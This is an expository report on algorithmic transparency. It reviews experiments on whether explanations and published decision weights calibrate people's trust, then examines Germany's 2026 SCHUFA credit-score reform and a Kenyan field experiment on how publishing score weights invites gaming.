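Developers often judge an explanation by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the model. High fidelity does not guarantee that the explanation identifies the factors the model uses. Suppose two facts about defendants always go together in the data. If the model uses the first fact and the explanation includes only the second, the explanation can match the model's answer for every defendant, and so have perfect fidelity, while being wrong about which fact the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such cases exist. They also show that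 a misleading explanation can come close to perfect fidelity when the other facts are enough to reconstruct a forbidden one, such as race, which a postal code can partly reveal.

For the experiment, 47 law students said which of 37 facts a bail model should use. They clearly favored excluding race and gender and including earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a rule that used race and gender but ignored the other two, and it was right in 83% of test cases. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the rule itself or one of three explanations, each with at least 97% fidelity to the rule, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

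| What the student saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The rule itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of the four | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, they were not judges, and nobody compared two versions side by side. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 9.1% and 88%. No student decided a bail case, so the study measured only reported trust.

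When shown the real rule, most people rejected a model they had good reason to reject, which is the effect supporters of publication hope for. This is consistent with the apartment experiments because the faults were different. The students could recognize the fault from the names of the factors, while the people pricing apartments had to notice that a reasonable-looking weight gave an absurd result in one case. A list of factors may be enough to expose the first kind of fault, but the weights alone did not help people catch the second.

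In a follow-up, six students could ask for different explanations, such as how the model treated people of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that letting readers choose the questions can partly remedy misleading explanations.

### How scored persons react to disappointing grades

Unlike the participants pricing apartments, people who receive a score have a stake in it. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied learners in an online course who graded one another's essays. Some graders are harsher or more careless than others, so an algorithm estimated each grader's bias and accuracy and adjusted the grades. Earlier research had found that such adjustments made peer grades about 30% more accurate.

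The experiment randomly assigned learners to three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, they saw the grade and a sentence saying that it came from their peers. At the middle level, they also read a short account of how the algorithm corrected for bias and accuracy. At the highest level, they saw that account plus each peer's raw grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it. The analysis covers 103 of the 120 learners who took part, with 39 at the lowest level, 34 at the middle and 30 at the highest.

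Learners then answered four questions about whether they understood the grading, found it fair and accurate, and trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec measured reported trust as the average of their answers, from 0 to 6, and counted a grade as disappointing if it was more than two points below the grade learners had given themselves.

| What the learner saw | Trust after a disappointing grade | Trust after an expected grade |
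|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, the procedure, raw grades and adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The level of explanation had no significant effect on trust when averaged over all learners, but it mattered to those who got a lower grade than they expected. These learners trusted the system much less than the others did when they saw only the grade. The gap disappeared when they were also given an explanation of the procedure, but it returned when they were shown the raw grades.

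Kizilcec gives two possible reasons for the reversal. The extra numbers may have confused people, who rated their own understanding higher when they saw only the procedure. Or the numbers may have drawn attention away from the fair procedure and back to the unwelcome result. Suppose a student hoped for 85 and received 70. If she sees raw grades of 80, 74 and 62, which average 72, she can now also complain that one peer was much harsher than the others and that an adjustment meant to make the grade fairer lowered it.

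The experiment is small, and part of the middle row's apparent success comes from a lower average among satisfied learners. Disappointed learners scored 0.70 higher than at the lowest level, while satisfied learners scored 0.48 lower, a drop that may be due to chance. The study also did not compare trust with the accuracy of each person's grade. A paragraph describing a fair procedure could reassure people just as well even if the algorithm worked badly. The student who sees the 62 trusts the system less but has the best evidence for an appeal.

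*From Opacity to Transparency* reports eight newer experiments on job candidates whose interviews were evaluated by an algorithm. Compared with human evaluation, the algorithm increased candidates' stress and made them present themselves more deceptively. Transparency about the evaluation brought both close to the levels seen with a human evaluator. This runs against the common expectation that candidates will use what they learn to fake better answers. It does not settle what happens when people learn the exact weights, which a field experiment in Kenya tested directly.

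Transparency toward the interviewees did not correct the decisions made about them. Evaluators who saw the AI's scores relied less on their own judgment, even though the scores failed to separate honest candidates from deceptive ones. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, likewise warn that isolated transparency measures can have considerable side effects, including automation bias (too much deference to a machine) and feedback loops such as self-fulfilling prophecies. Someone who learns that a system rates them as unreliable may start to act that way, which makes the score look more accurate than it was.

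### Revealing detail in stages

If too little explanation leaves people suspicious and too much overwhelms them, an operator could start with a simple explanation and let people ask for more. Springer and Whittaker (2018) arrived at this idea in *Progressive Disclosure* using a program called the E-meter, which rated the mood of a piece of writing from 0 to 100. It used a weighted sum over the 600 words that best predicted how people had rated their own moods, and it was off by about 16 points on average.

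One version showed only a gauge. The other also colored each word according to how the model scored it, which gave users a rough view of the weights. After seeing a simulation, people expected the detailed version to be slightly more accurate. After writing with both versions, the 74 participants in the analysis split 37 to 37 over which they would use again, and their reported trust in the two did not differ.

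Some who chose the detailed version valued knowing what the program was doing. Others found the colors distracting, or lost confidence when they saw a mistake. One had written about feeling isolated and saw that the model had marked "isolated" as unimportant. But hiding the weights also misled people. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge did so partly because they thought it took the whole text into account, which it could not do, since both versions used the same word weights.

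A second study interviewed twelve students, half of whom saw the colored words only after they had finished writing. Several assumed the score was a simple ratio of positive to negative words, and were confused when a mostly green paragraph got a slightly negative score. One student worked out that "upset" counted for much more than the mildly positive words around it. Others objected that the model gave "I" a slightly negative weight, although research links frequent use of the word to low mood. Disclosing a correct weight can therefore lower trust if readers don't know the reason for it.

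Springer and Whittaker concluded that designers should start with simplified feedback and offer detail to people who want it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, and add that users could record their own judgment first. Kizilcec would explain the procedure to people whose result surprised them. In the messaging service, the football secretary might first see that her near-identical messages had led to a review, and open the weights only if she wanted to dispute it.

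None of these studies tested whether staging improves trust or decisions. Springer and Whittaker favor early feedback that hides possible errors, so that users can form a working idea of the system. That may do little harm in a mood diary, but a moderator who is satisfied with the first screen of an oversight system might never open the second, and would keep trusting a score without seeing its mistakes.

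### Newer experiments with explanations in words

The apartment model had a handful of weights, whereas many current systems give explanations in sentences. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly show the same gap between how people feel about an explanation and how well they decide.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of a set of hard questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. The participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by copying its answers. The sample seems to have been small, since the reported test statistics correspond to about 27 sets of responses.

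*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by language models. The kind of explanation changed how often people followed the AI but had no detectable effect on how often they were right. People seemed to follow the AI less when the explanation was extremely persuasive, perhaps because they found it unconvincing. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) let people question an assistant about an AI's advice. Higher trust went with fewer cases of wrongly ignoring the AI but more cases of wrongly following it, and the two effects canceled out. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed explanations from GPT-4 led specialists to defer to its recommendations even when they were wrong.

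*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment, partly corrects this picture. It found that plain-language explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (uncertainty range 0% to 33%), a gain of 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points depending on the form of the advice. People who read the explanations were not measurably worse at overruling the AI when it was wrong.

The same experiment also split the AI's combined advice into its components, which did reduce how often people corrected the AI's mistakes. The components were not decision weights, but this is the closest recent parallel to the apartment study. Both suggest that breaking a result into parts can make people less willing to overrule it, and this experiment found the effect even in a setting where a verbal explanation helped.

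Examples may work better than either. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarizes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified records and short texts with an AI's help. Showing them similar past cases improved their overall performance, but highlighting the features that had influenced the AI did not. A moderator could likewise see two earlier accounts similar to the secretary's and what reviewers decided about them.

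### A display of a chatbot's internal activity

Researchers have also shown ordinary users information from inside a neural network. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot. Before chatting with it, 42 of them saw a circular chart predicting how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

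To make the chart, the researchers had a small open-weight model answer questions in opposite styles, for example with and without empathy. They averaged its internal activity for each style and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction for the trait. The score measured how far the activity produced by a user's instructions pointed in that direction. These scores summarize thousands of internal values and are not decision weights.

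People who saw the chart reported more trust in their chatbot than people who didn't, 5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale, a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations. They rated the chart very helpful, and most wanted to use it again. But they revised their instructions no more often than the others, their final chatbots scored about the same on every trait, and they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior.

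Even the increase in trust is uncertain. The change in trust over the chat did not differ significantly between the groups, and the difference in trust afterward was only just significant. Before seeing any chart, people had misjudged eleven of fifteen traits and had underestimated sycophancy. The researchers did not ask them to predict the traits again afterward, so the study cannot show whether the chart corrected their mistakes. The chart was also least reliable for hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, which matters to safety. In the researchers' own checks, the intended level of a trait explained only 34% of the variation in scores for hallucination, compared with up to 90% for other traits.

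### Reported trust and well-founded trust

The experiments differ in whether they could detect misplaced trust.

| Study | Measure | Could it detect misplaced trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Reliance, plus stated confidence | Yes, on apartments the model overpriced |
| Ahn and colleagues | Reliance | Yes, from what the couples did |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | Reported trust | Partly, by comparison with people who saw the real rule |
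| Kizilcec | Reported trust | No |
| Springer and Whittaker | Reported trust and preference | No, users judged accuracy themselves |
| Karny and colleagues | Reported trust and design choices | No |
| *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* | Both | Yes |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | Confidence and correct answers | Yes |
| *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* | Reliance | Yes |
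| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Reliance | Yes |

The wider literature relies more on questionnaires. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. Sixty measured trust mainly with surveys, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. The correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.19 to 0.20. Squaring it suggests that explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the differences in trust. Results also varied much more between studies than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to any particular disclosure. Because the analysis did not separate deserved from undeserved trust, even a strong correlation would not have shown that trust was better calibrated.

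Other influences on trust can outweigh the numbers. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that calculated their personal carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of its data, methods and limitations, but the account did little to change their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted it largely because they believed researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company.

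## SCHUFA: a credit score whose points were published

SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit bureau. It collects records of how people borrow and pay, and sells businesses an estimate of how reliably each person will pay. In March 2026 it replaced a secret formula with a score that anyone can add up on paper. The participants in the experiments had little at stake, but someone with a poor SCHUFA score can be refused a loan, an apartment or a phone contract.

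SCHUFA is a private company whose files cover almost every adult in Germany. Jäger (2026) reports in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* that it holds data on about 68 million people and that about 11,000 businesses, the score users, can request this data.

### Why the formula was secret

*Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026) describes the exact calculation of the score as a closely guarded trade secret. The official reason was to prevent manipulation, according to Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator so will die Schufa ihr Image aufpolieren* (2022). In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA had to tell people which of their data it used, but not how much each item counted.

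For its older scores, SCHUFA lists the types of data it may use, such as past defaults and recent applications for credit, but not their weights. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a regional consumer advice center, mentions a suspicion that even divorces or the make of a person's car might count. In 2022 SCHUFA introduced an online simulator, but Basic Thinking found that it gave only a superficial view of the scoring.

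Consumers also saw a different score from the ones businesses used. Huertas explains in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that SCHUFA had given consumers a general "Basisscore" since 2008, while selling six separate scores to industries such as banking, retail and telecommunications. Someone with a good Basisscore could therefore be turned down because of an industry score they had never seen.

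### The right to meaningful information

Two articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation apply to credit scores. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. Article 15 lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. A credit bureau could try to avoid both by arguing that it only calculated a number and the bank made the decision.

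The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a business relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. The scored person can then ask for a human review, give their own view and contest the result.

The court's second ruling, C-203/22 of February 2025, dealt with how much a company must explain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, since she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that a company could explain how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been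 different.

A company that considers part of this information a trade secret must give the disputed part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the customer's right to know against the company's interests and decides what she may see. Huertas concludes that companies must communicate the key factors, their relative weight and the general method, but not always the full algorithm. SCHUFA describes its reform as voluntary, but Huertas notes that commentators thought the rulings had made greater openness practically unavoidable.

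Germany has since added its own rule, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. Schaaf reports that since November 20, 2026, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most. By then it had published much more than that about its new score. According to ntv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026), the Federal Court of Justice was examining in October how fully SCHUFA should have explained its earlier method.

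### The published points

The new score, launched on March 17, 2026, uses twelve criteria instead of the about 250 data points that Huertas counts. SCHUFA gives points for each criterion and adds them up. The table applies the published points to Jana, an invented tenant with a good payment record.

| Criterion | Possible points | Jana's record | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
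| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 10 years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 5 years | 59 |
| Age of current address | 0–94 | 10 years | 63 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for bank accounts and credit cards, past year | 0–117 | None | 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| Installment loans taken out, past year | 0–66 | None | 66 |
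| Longest remaining term of an installment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Installment loan status | 0–19 | No loan | 9 |
| Mortgage, or guarantee for one | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check on record | 0–38 | Yes | 38 |
| Total | 100–999 | | 833 |

The lowest possible points add up to 100 and the highest to 999, which are the two ends of SCHUFA's scale. Expatica's *Credit score in Germany* puts the top class at 776 to 999, so Jana's score is well within it. The next table shows how each action would change her score if nothing else in her record changed.

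| What Jana does | Points lost | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Moves house | 63 | 770 |
| Moves house, and a new internet provider checks her credit | 94 | 739 |
| Opens an account at another bank and keeps the old one | 35 | 798 |
| Replaces her account and card and closes the old ones | 143 | 690 |
| Settles a bill after SCHUFA has recorded a default | 164 | 669 |

Moving house takes Jana just below the top class. SCHUFA gives no points for an address until the seventh month, when it gives six. That would bring her to 776, the lowest score in the top class. Moving also often means signing new contracts. If an internet provider checks her credit, that adds a third inquiry from outside banking, and she loses another 31 points. As SCHUFA explains, each company decides whether to make such a check, so Jana cannot fully control this part of her score.

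She loses far fewer points if she opens a second bank account. SCHUFA counts all inquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards within 28 days as one, so she can compare several banks and take out a card with the new account without losing more than 35 points. The loss of 143 points assumes that her closed account and card no longer count toward the age criteria. A year later, if she applied for nothing else, she would regain 35 points for inquiries and have 12 for the account and 23 for the card, which would bring her to 760.

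By these figures, replacing an account and card lowers the score almost as much as a recently settled default. An unpaid default is far more serious, because SCHUFA then calculates no score and tells the inquiring business about the default. SCHUFA records a late bill as a default only if, among other conditions, the customer has not disputed the debt and has received at least two written reminders.

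The published points also show that payment defaults can change a score less than the two kinds of inquiry combined. SCHUFA describes defaults as a major factor worth up to 264 points, but everyone who receives a score gets at least 100 of those, so the criterion can change a score by at most 164. The two kinds of inquiry can together change it by 216. These ranges are only a rough guide to importance, since they don't show how many people fall into each category, but nobody outside SCHUFA could have made even this comparison under the old formula.

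Some of the aggregation rule is still missing. Jana can calculate that a move would bring her score to 770, but she can't tell whether a particular bank would lend to someone with that score. Each business sets its own threshold, and Jäger notes that banks may also consider income and spending. SCHUFA also says that an inquiry from a debt collector lowers a score for twelve months, but its page on payment defaults does not give the number of points.

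### What people complained about

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from the federation of German consumer organizations, analyzes cases that people brought to regional advice centers between March and May 2026. Many described a sudden drop in their rating although neither their finances nor their payment behavior had changed. One man had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, but a score of 695. Another person had moved up under the old system and fallen sharply under the new one a day later.

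None of the twelve criteria measures savings or income, so the published points explain why the first man's savings did not help him. But people whose rating fell could not work out why from the new points alone, because they also needed the old weights, which SCHUFA had kept secret. Some who asked for an explanation received only general information about the method. One complained that he could not see which factors had caused the change or how to improve his score, though he complained the day after the launch and may not have found the table yet.

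Other people understood the criteria but thought they had little to do with whether someone pays their bills. They objected to losing points for moving, for switching to a cheaper bank or electricity supplier, or for never having needed credit. One asked what his home had to do with his finances. Another concluded that the score rewarded people for living on credit.

The last objection is partly right. According to SCHUFA, someone without a credit card gets 24 points, while someone who has had a card for fifteen years gets 81. But a new card earns no points for six months, and SCHUFA gives no points for loan status while an installment loan is open. The score rewards a long record of managing credit more than being in debt. Now that the weights are public, people can have this argument about particular criteria.

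Publishing the points also helps people see how much an error could lower their score. One man found that SCHUFA had the wrong record of how long he had lived at his address. If the error made a ten-year residence look new, it would lower his score by 63 points. SCHUFA offered to correct it only if he supplied a registration certificate, which he would have to pay for.

Some people told the advice centers that they felt forced to consider the score when deciding whether to change suppliers or sign a contract. One 22-year-old felt that the system treated ordinary parts of being young, such as a short history of contracts and addresses, as signs of risk.

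The vzbv warns that its cases cannot show how common any of these problems are. Advisers write up cases that strike them as unusual, and people whose scores rose have little reason to visit an advice center. According to SCHUFA's own figures, which Huertas reports, 83% of people stayed in the same score class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. If those shares applied to all 68 million people on file, about 5.4 million would have moved down, so even a very good reform could produce thousands of complaints. Disappointment may also have affected how people judged the system, as it did in Kizilcec's grading experiment.

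### SCHUFA's replies and the other scores

SCHUFA denies that the score treats young people unfairly. It told Jäger that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 were in the "good" or "excellent" class, and that the new score could improve quickly. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* reports that a consumer advice center considered the complaint only partly justified.

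The points support that assessment. A 22-year-old with a four-year-old bank account, no defaults, no card or loans, no recent inquiries and an identity check on record would score 737 just after moving. That is respectable, but 39 points below the top class. Jana has the same clean payment record and scores almost 100 points more, mostly because she has had her address, account and card for longer.

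SCHUFA replies that it has already relaxed the rule on inquiries. Comparison websites used to trigger a SCHUFA inquiry for every credit card request, so a careful shopper could look like someone desperate for credit. The 28-day rule reduces this problem. SCHUFA also reports that inquiries now account for about 20% of the score, down from 40% in the old score for banks.

A more serious problem is that many businesses do not use the published score. At launch, SCHUFA said that about 25% of the companies that had used its industry scores were using the published one, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expected about 50% of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to use it by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their regulator's approval to switch, so SCHUFA will keep the old scores available until the end of 2028.

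So Jana may calculate 833 correctly and still be turned down because of a score she cannot reproduce. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice center in North Rhine-Westphalia made a criticism similar to Jäger's. She said that during the transition it is unclear which score a business uses and how SCHUFA calculates it.

In September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA had still other models. Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) writes that they include a separate score for mortgages. According to ntv's *Bericht* (2026), the score was supposed to be understandable to everyone from March, but the investigation found several catches. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) argued that the additional scores were turning SCHUFA's transparency campaign into a trust problem.

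Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that SCHUFA rejected the criticism. Businesses can request additional credit data from SCHUFA, and a mortgage lender may reasonably want a more specialized assessment than a shoe shop needs. But SCHUFA had advertised the new score as "completely transparent" and promised that people and companies would see the same number. Someone who took these claims to cover every SCHUFA assessment would trust the published table too much, even though every number in it was correct.

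### Two changes at once

SCHUFA published its weights and changed its formula on the same day, so it is hard to tell what effect publishing the weights had. It also opened free online accounts where people can see their data and scores.

The new formula would have moved 17% of people into a different class even if SCHUFA had kept it secret, so publishing it did not cause the drops among them. The smaller penalty for comparing credit cards also comes from the new formula. But people could object to particular criteria, such as the age of an address, because SCHUFA had published the criteria and their points. People would probably not feel they had to plan a move around their score unless the formula penalized moving and they knew about the penalty.

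SCHUFA simplified the formula partly because it had decided to publish it. It could have released all 250 data points and their weights, but hardly anyone could have used them to check a score by hand. Reducing them to twelve made the rule readable but may have discarded information that helped predict who would pay. Huertas warns lenders that this could reduce the score's predictive power and that they may need other data or models to compensate. If so, publishing an understandable score would lead some lenders to use additional scores that people cannot see.

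SCHUFA's timetable offers one way to study the effect of publication separately. Business customers could test and use the new score from April 2025, almost a year before its public launch. If people who scored 800 before the launch and people who scored 800 after it repaid equally well, publication would have done little harm to the score's accuracy. If the later group defaulted more often, gaming would be a possible explanation, but a researcher would also have to allow for changes in the economy and in the businesses using the score.

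### Trust, accuracy and gaming

The complaints and press reports show that some people distrust the new score, but they don't show whether the average person trusts SCHUFA more or less than before. To find out whether people's trust is better calibrated, researchers would also have to ask them in a survey what they think a move or a missed payment would do to their score, and whether they know that a bank might use a different one.

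SCHUFA has said that its new score predicts defaults well and that tests by business customers confirmed this, but Huertas reports the claim without error rates. SCHUFA does give reasons for its criteria, such as that people who have lived at an address for only a short time are more likely to get into payment difficulties. But its page on that criterion does not give the size of the difference or show whether it remains among people with the same income or age. With the points alone, outsiders can check that SCHUFA added up a score correctly, but not how well the score predicts defaults.

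SCHUFA has become much more open to people changing their scores. It kept the old formula secret to prevent manipulation, but Huertas lists "influenceability" among the four principles behind the new one. SCHUFA's *Can I improve my scores* recommends paying bills on time, taking one large loan instead of several small ones, keeping financial products for a long time and making applications for a new product close together.

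These pieces of advice have different effects on what the score is meant to predict. Paying on time is a real improvement. Applying to several banks within 28 days may correct an error, because a careful shopper is then not scored as someone who urgently needs credit. Keeping an unwanted credit card open for its age points comes closer to gaming, since it makes the customer no more likely to pay a bill. So does taking out a small loan just to repay it, which would eventually raise the loan status from 9 points to 19, though the borrower would lose points for the new loan in the meantime.

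Other criteria are hard to game. Up to 244 points depend on how long a person has had their address, bank contract and credit card, and nobody can quickly lengthen those histories. Businesses report defaults, so people cannot simply enter a better payment record for themselves. These features may explain why SCHUFA was willing to publish its points, but publication may still have made the score less accurate. Researchers measured this kind of loss directly in a field experiment in Kenya.

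### Pressure to conform

The criteria that are hardest to game can also burden people the most. Jana cannot fake years at the same address, but she could turn down a better job in another city to keep her points. Staying would not necessarily make her any more likely to pay her bills.

The philosopher Hao Wang developed a broader version of this concern in *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022), using the American FICO credit score as an example. Publishing a score's criteria tells people what kind of customer the score rates highly. Because a good score brings rewards and a bad one brings penalties, people have reason to become more like that customer. They may then see the criteria as an objective standard of responsible behavior instead of one company's choices. Wang argues that even accurate disclosure can give the company power over people in this way, and that using it can be manipulation.

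Ulrik Franke replied in the same year that following a published rule can be good for the person who follows it. Someone who starts paying bills on time because FICO rewards it may also avoid late fees and debt. This argument applies well to payment defaults but is weaker for the age of an address, where following the rule may mean turning down a better home or job.

Whether Wang is right to call this manipulation depends on what the word means. On one view, manipulating people means exploiting their vulnerabilities. This is hard to apply to a published score, because almost everyone sometimes takes existing rules for granted, a much more general weakness than being poor or inexperienced. It is also unclear that people would be better off if the same score were secret. They would still face its consequences, and might act on rumors about divorces and cars.

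Another account, the indifference view, judges influence by the aims of the person or company exerting it. On this view, influence is manipulative if they choose it because it works and do not care whether it helps people see good reasons for acting. A company could manipulate people in this sense even if they benefited. Publishing the same table would not be manipulative if a wish to give people reasons helped determine how the company disclosed the rule.

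SCHUFA's disclosure partly meets this standard. SCHUFA explains each criterion as well as giving the numbers, and it says that a long record of keeping to contracts is evidence of reliability. It could give people much better reasons by publishing default rates for those who had recently moved and for otherwise similar people who had not. Jana could then judge whether the penalty for moving was justified, as well as see how to avoid it.

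The complaints to the vzbv provide mixed evidence for Wang's account. Some people felt pressure to adapt, as Wang would expect, but they had not accepted the criteria as objective, since they called them contradictory and asked why a home or a credit card should matter. Advice centers are more likely to hear from people who question a rule than from those who quietly accept it, so many others could still have accepted the criteria.

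## The Kenya phone experiment: what published weights cost in accuracy

SCHUFA changed its formula when it published the points, so its reform does not show how much publication alone may reduce accuracy. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025; final version listed by EconPapers in a 2026 issue of the American Economic Review) describes an experiment in Nairobi that measured this directly. Researchers showed a score's decision weights to some randomly chosen people, hid them from others, and compared the score's error in each group. Publishing the weights of an ordinary score raised its error by 23%. The increase was about half as large for a score designed to withstand gaming.

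### Paying people to use their phones like high earners

Digital lenders in Kenya give small loans through smartphone apps that compute a credit score from how applicants use their phones. In 2018 about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they built an app that made similar judgments and paid people directly. With the Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners. The app captured more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number and timing of a person's calls and texts, and which apps they opened.

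In some weeks participants received a fixed payment and used their phones normally. In other weeks the app paid them for one behavior, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, which showed how easily people could change each signal.

The main test ran from November 2019 to January 2020. The app now offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed from a person's phone use that they were a high earner. Other versions rewarded people for looking intelligent, married or skilled with technology. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a standard method that fits weights to past data and drops signals that add little. For income, in shillings, it was

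score = 301 + 0.625 × calls made − 0.395 × texts sent + 0.065 × texts received.

The researchers limited each rule to three signals so that people could read it on a small screen. Participants in the secret group knew what the app was trying to guess and how much they could earn. The other group also saw the weights in words, such as "5 Ksh. for every 10 calls you make", and could move sliders to see how much they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts. Nobody who had seen the weights for a target later joined the secret group for the same target.

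Making more phone calls does not raise anyone's income, so every change in these signals was gaming. A score that also prompts real improvement might lose less accuracy when its operator publishes the weights.

### A model of how much people will fake

To predict gaming, Björkegren and colleagues assume that each person has a natural level of every behavior and that each further step away from that level is harder than the last. Skipping one text is easy, but skipping the twentieth may mean leaving a friend without an answer. If d is the distance from the natural level, the total cost of the change is ½ × c × d², where c measures how hard the behavior is to fake.

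At distance d, one more step costs about c × d and earns the weight w. A person who wants the most money for the least trouble keeps going until the two are equal, which happens at d = w / c. With several signals, the same reasoning gives

new behavior = x + C⁻¹β,

where x is the list of natural behaviors, β is the list of weights and C is a matrix, or table, of costs. The diagonal of the matrix holds the value of c for each signal. The other entries record whether changing one behavior makes another easier or harder to change. The researchers could not estimate most of those entries precisely and set them to zero, so each prediction reduces to dividing a weight by a cost.

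The experiment used the weeks that rewarded a single behavior to estimate the cost of changing each of more than 60 behaviors. The cost was 0.035 for texts sent and 0.480 for calls made, so changing the weekly number by ten costs a typical person the equivalent of 1.75 cents for texts and 24 cents for calls. Incoming calls are harder to fake than outgoing ones because someone else has to make them, and average call length is harder still.

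The next table compares the model's predictions for the ordinary income rule with what people did when they could see the weights. The margins are approximate 95% ranges calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Signal | Weight | Cost | Predicted weekly change | Observed weekly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | 0.035 | 11.3 fewer | 17.5 fewer (± 22) |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0.037 | 1.8 more | 6.5 fewer (± 37) |
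| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.480 | 1.3 more | 13.7 more (± 25) |

The observed changes are too noisy to test the model. All three predictions fall within the margins, but so does no change at all.

Across all the targets, 75% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction the rule rewarded when people saw the weights, compared with 39% when they did not. People in the income group who did not see the weights sent more texts and made fewer calls than usual, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. They may have tried to game the rule and guessed wrong, but these changes may also be due to chance.

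### Why differences between people do the damage

Faking a signal raises the score by the weight times the change, or w² / c. For the ordinary income rule, this adds 4.5 cents for texts sent, 0.8 for calls and 0.1 for texts received, or about 5 cents in total. The model predicts that publishing this rule would increase its typical error by 13 cents, from $3.574 to $3.702. A uniform 5-cent rise in scores would not explain that increase, because it would leave the ranking unchanged and the operator could subtract it.

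The extra error comes from people who game the rule much more or much less than average. Suppose a low earner has a free afternoon to make calls, while a busy high earner ignores the offer. A high score could then reflect either high income or spare time. Björkegren and colleagues call this "manipulation noise". They estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds faking twice as easy as someone at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier than others, so publication probably moved some money toward them.

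Gaming can also make a score more accurate if the people the operator wants to select are the best at it. In one of the researchers' simulations where this was true, an ordinary rule's squared error fell from 24.6 to 20.5 once people responded to the rule. When those people were worse at gaming, the error rose to 80.1. An employer hiring programmers, for example, might not mind if the best candidates were also the best at working out its screening rule.

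### Training a rule to expect gaming

Ordinary training looks for the weights that best fit people's natural behavior. It chooses them to make the average of

(y − α − β·x)²

as small as possible, where y is the correct payment and α is the constant. A strategy-robust rule instead minimizes the average of

(y − α − β·(x + C⁻¹β))².

The weights now appear twice because they affect both how the rule scores behavior and how people behave. For each possible set of weights, the computer predicts what people would do if they knew the weights, then measures the error. It also averages over many levels of gaming ability, since the operator doesn't know who will be good at gaming the rule.

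For income, this produced

score = 305 + 0.542 × calls made − 0.107 × texts sent − 0.121 × evening texts.

Evening texts, those sent or received between 6 and 10 p.m., have a cost of 0.057, somewhat higher than that of texts in general. The robust rule drops incoming texts and cuts the weight on calls by 13% and on texts sent by 73%. Because the gain from faking depends on the square of the weight, the 73% cut removes 93% of what a person could earn by sending fewer texts. The total gain from gaming falls from about 5.4 cents to 1.2 cents.

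These figures slightly understate the remaining incentive. Someone who skips sending a text at 8 p.m. lowers two signals at once and earns 0.228 shillings, but the zeros in the model's cost matrix treat those signals as unrelated.

The robust rule gives up a little accuracy on natural behavior in exchange for this protection. Its error in the weeks without incentives was $3.583, compared with $3.574 for the ordinary rule.

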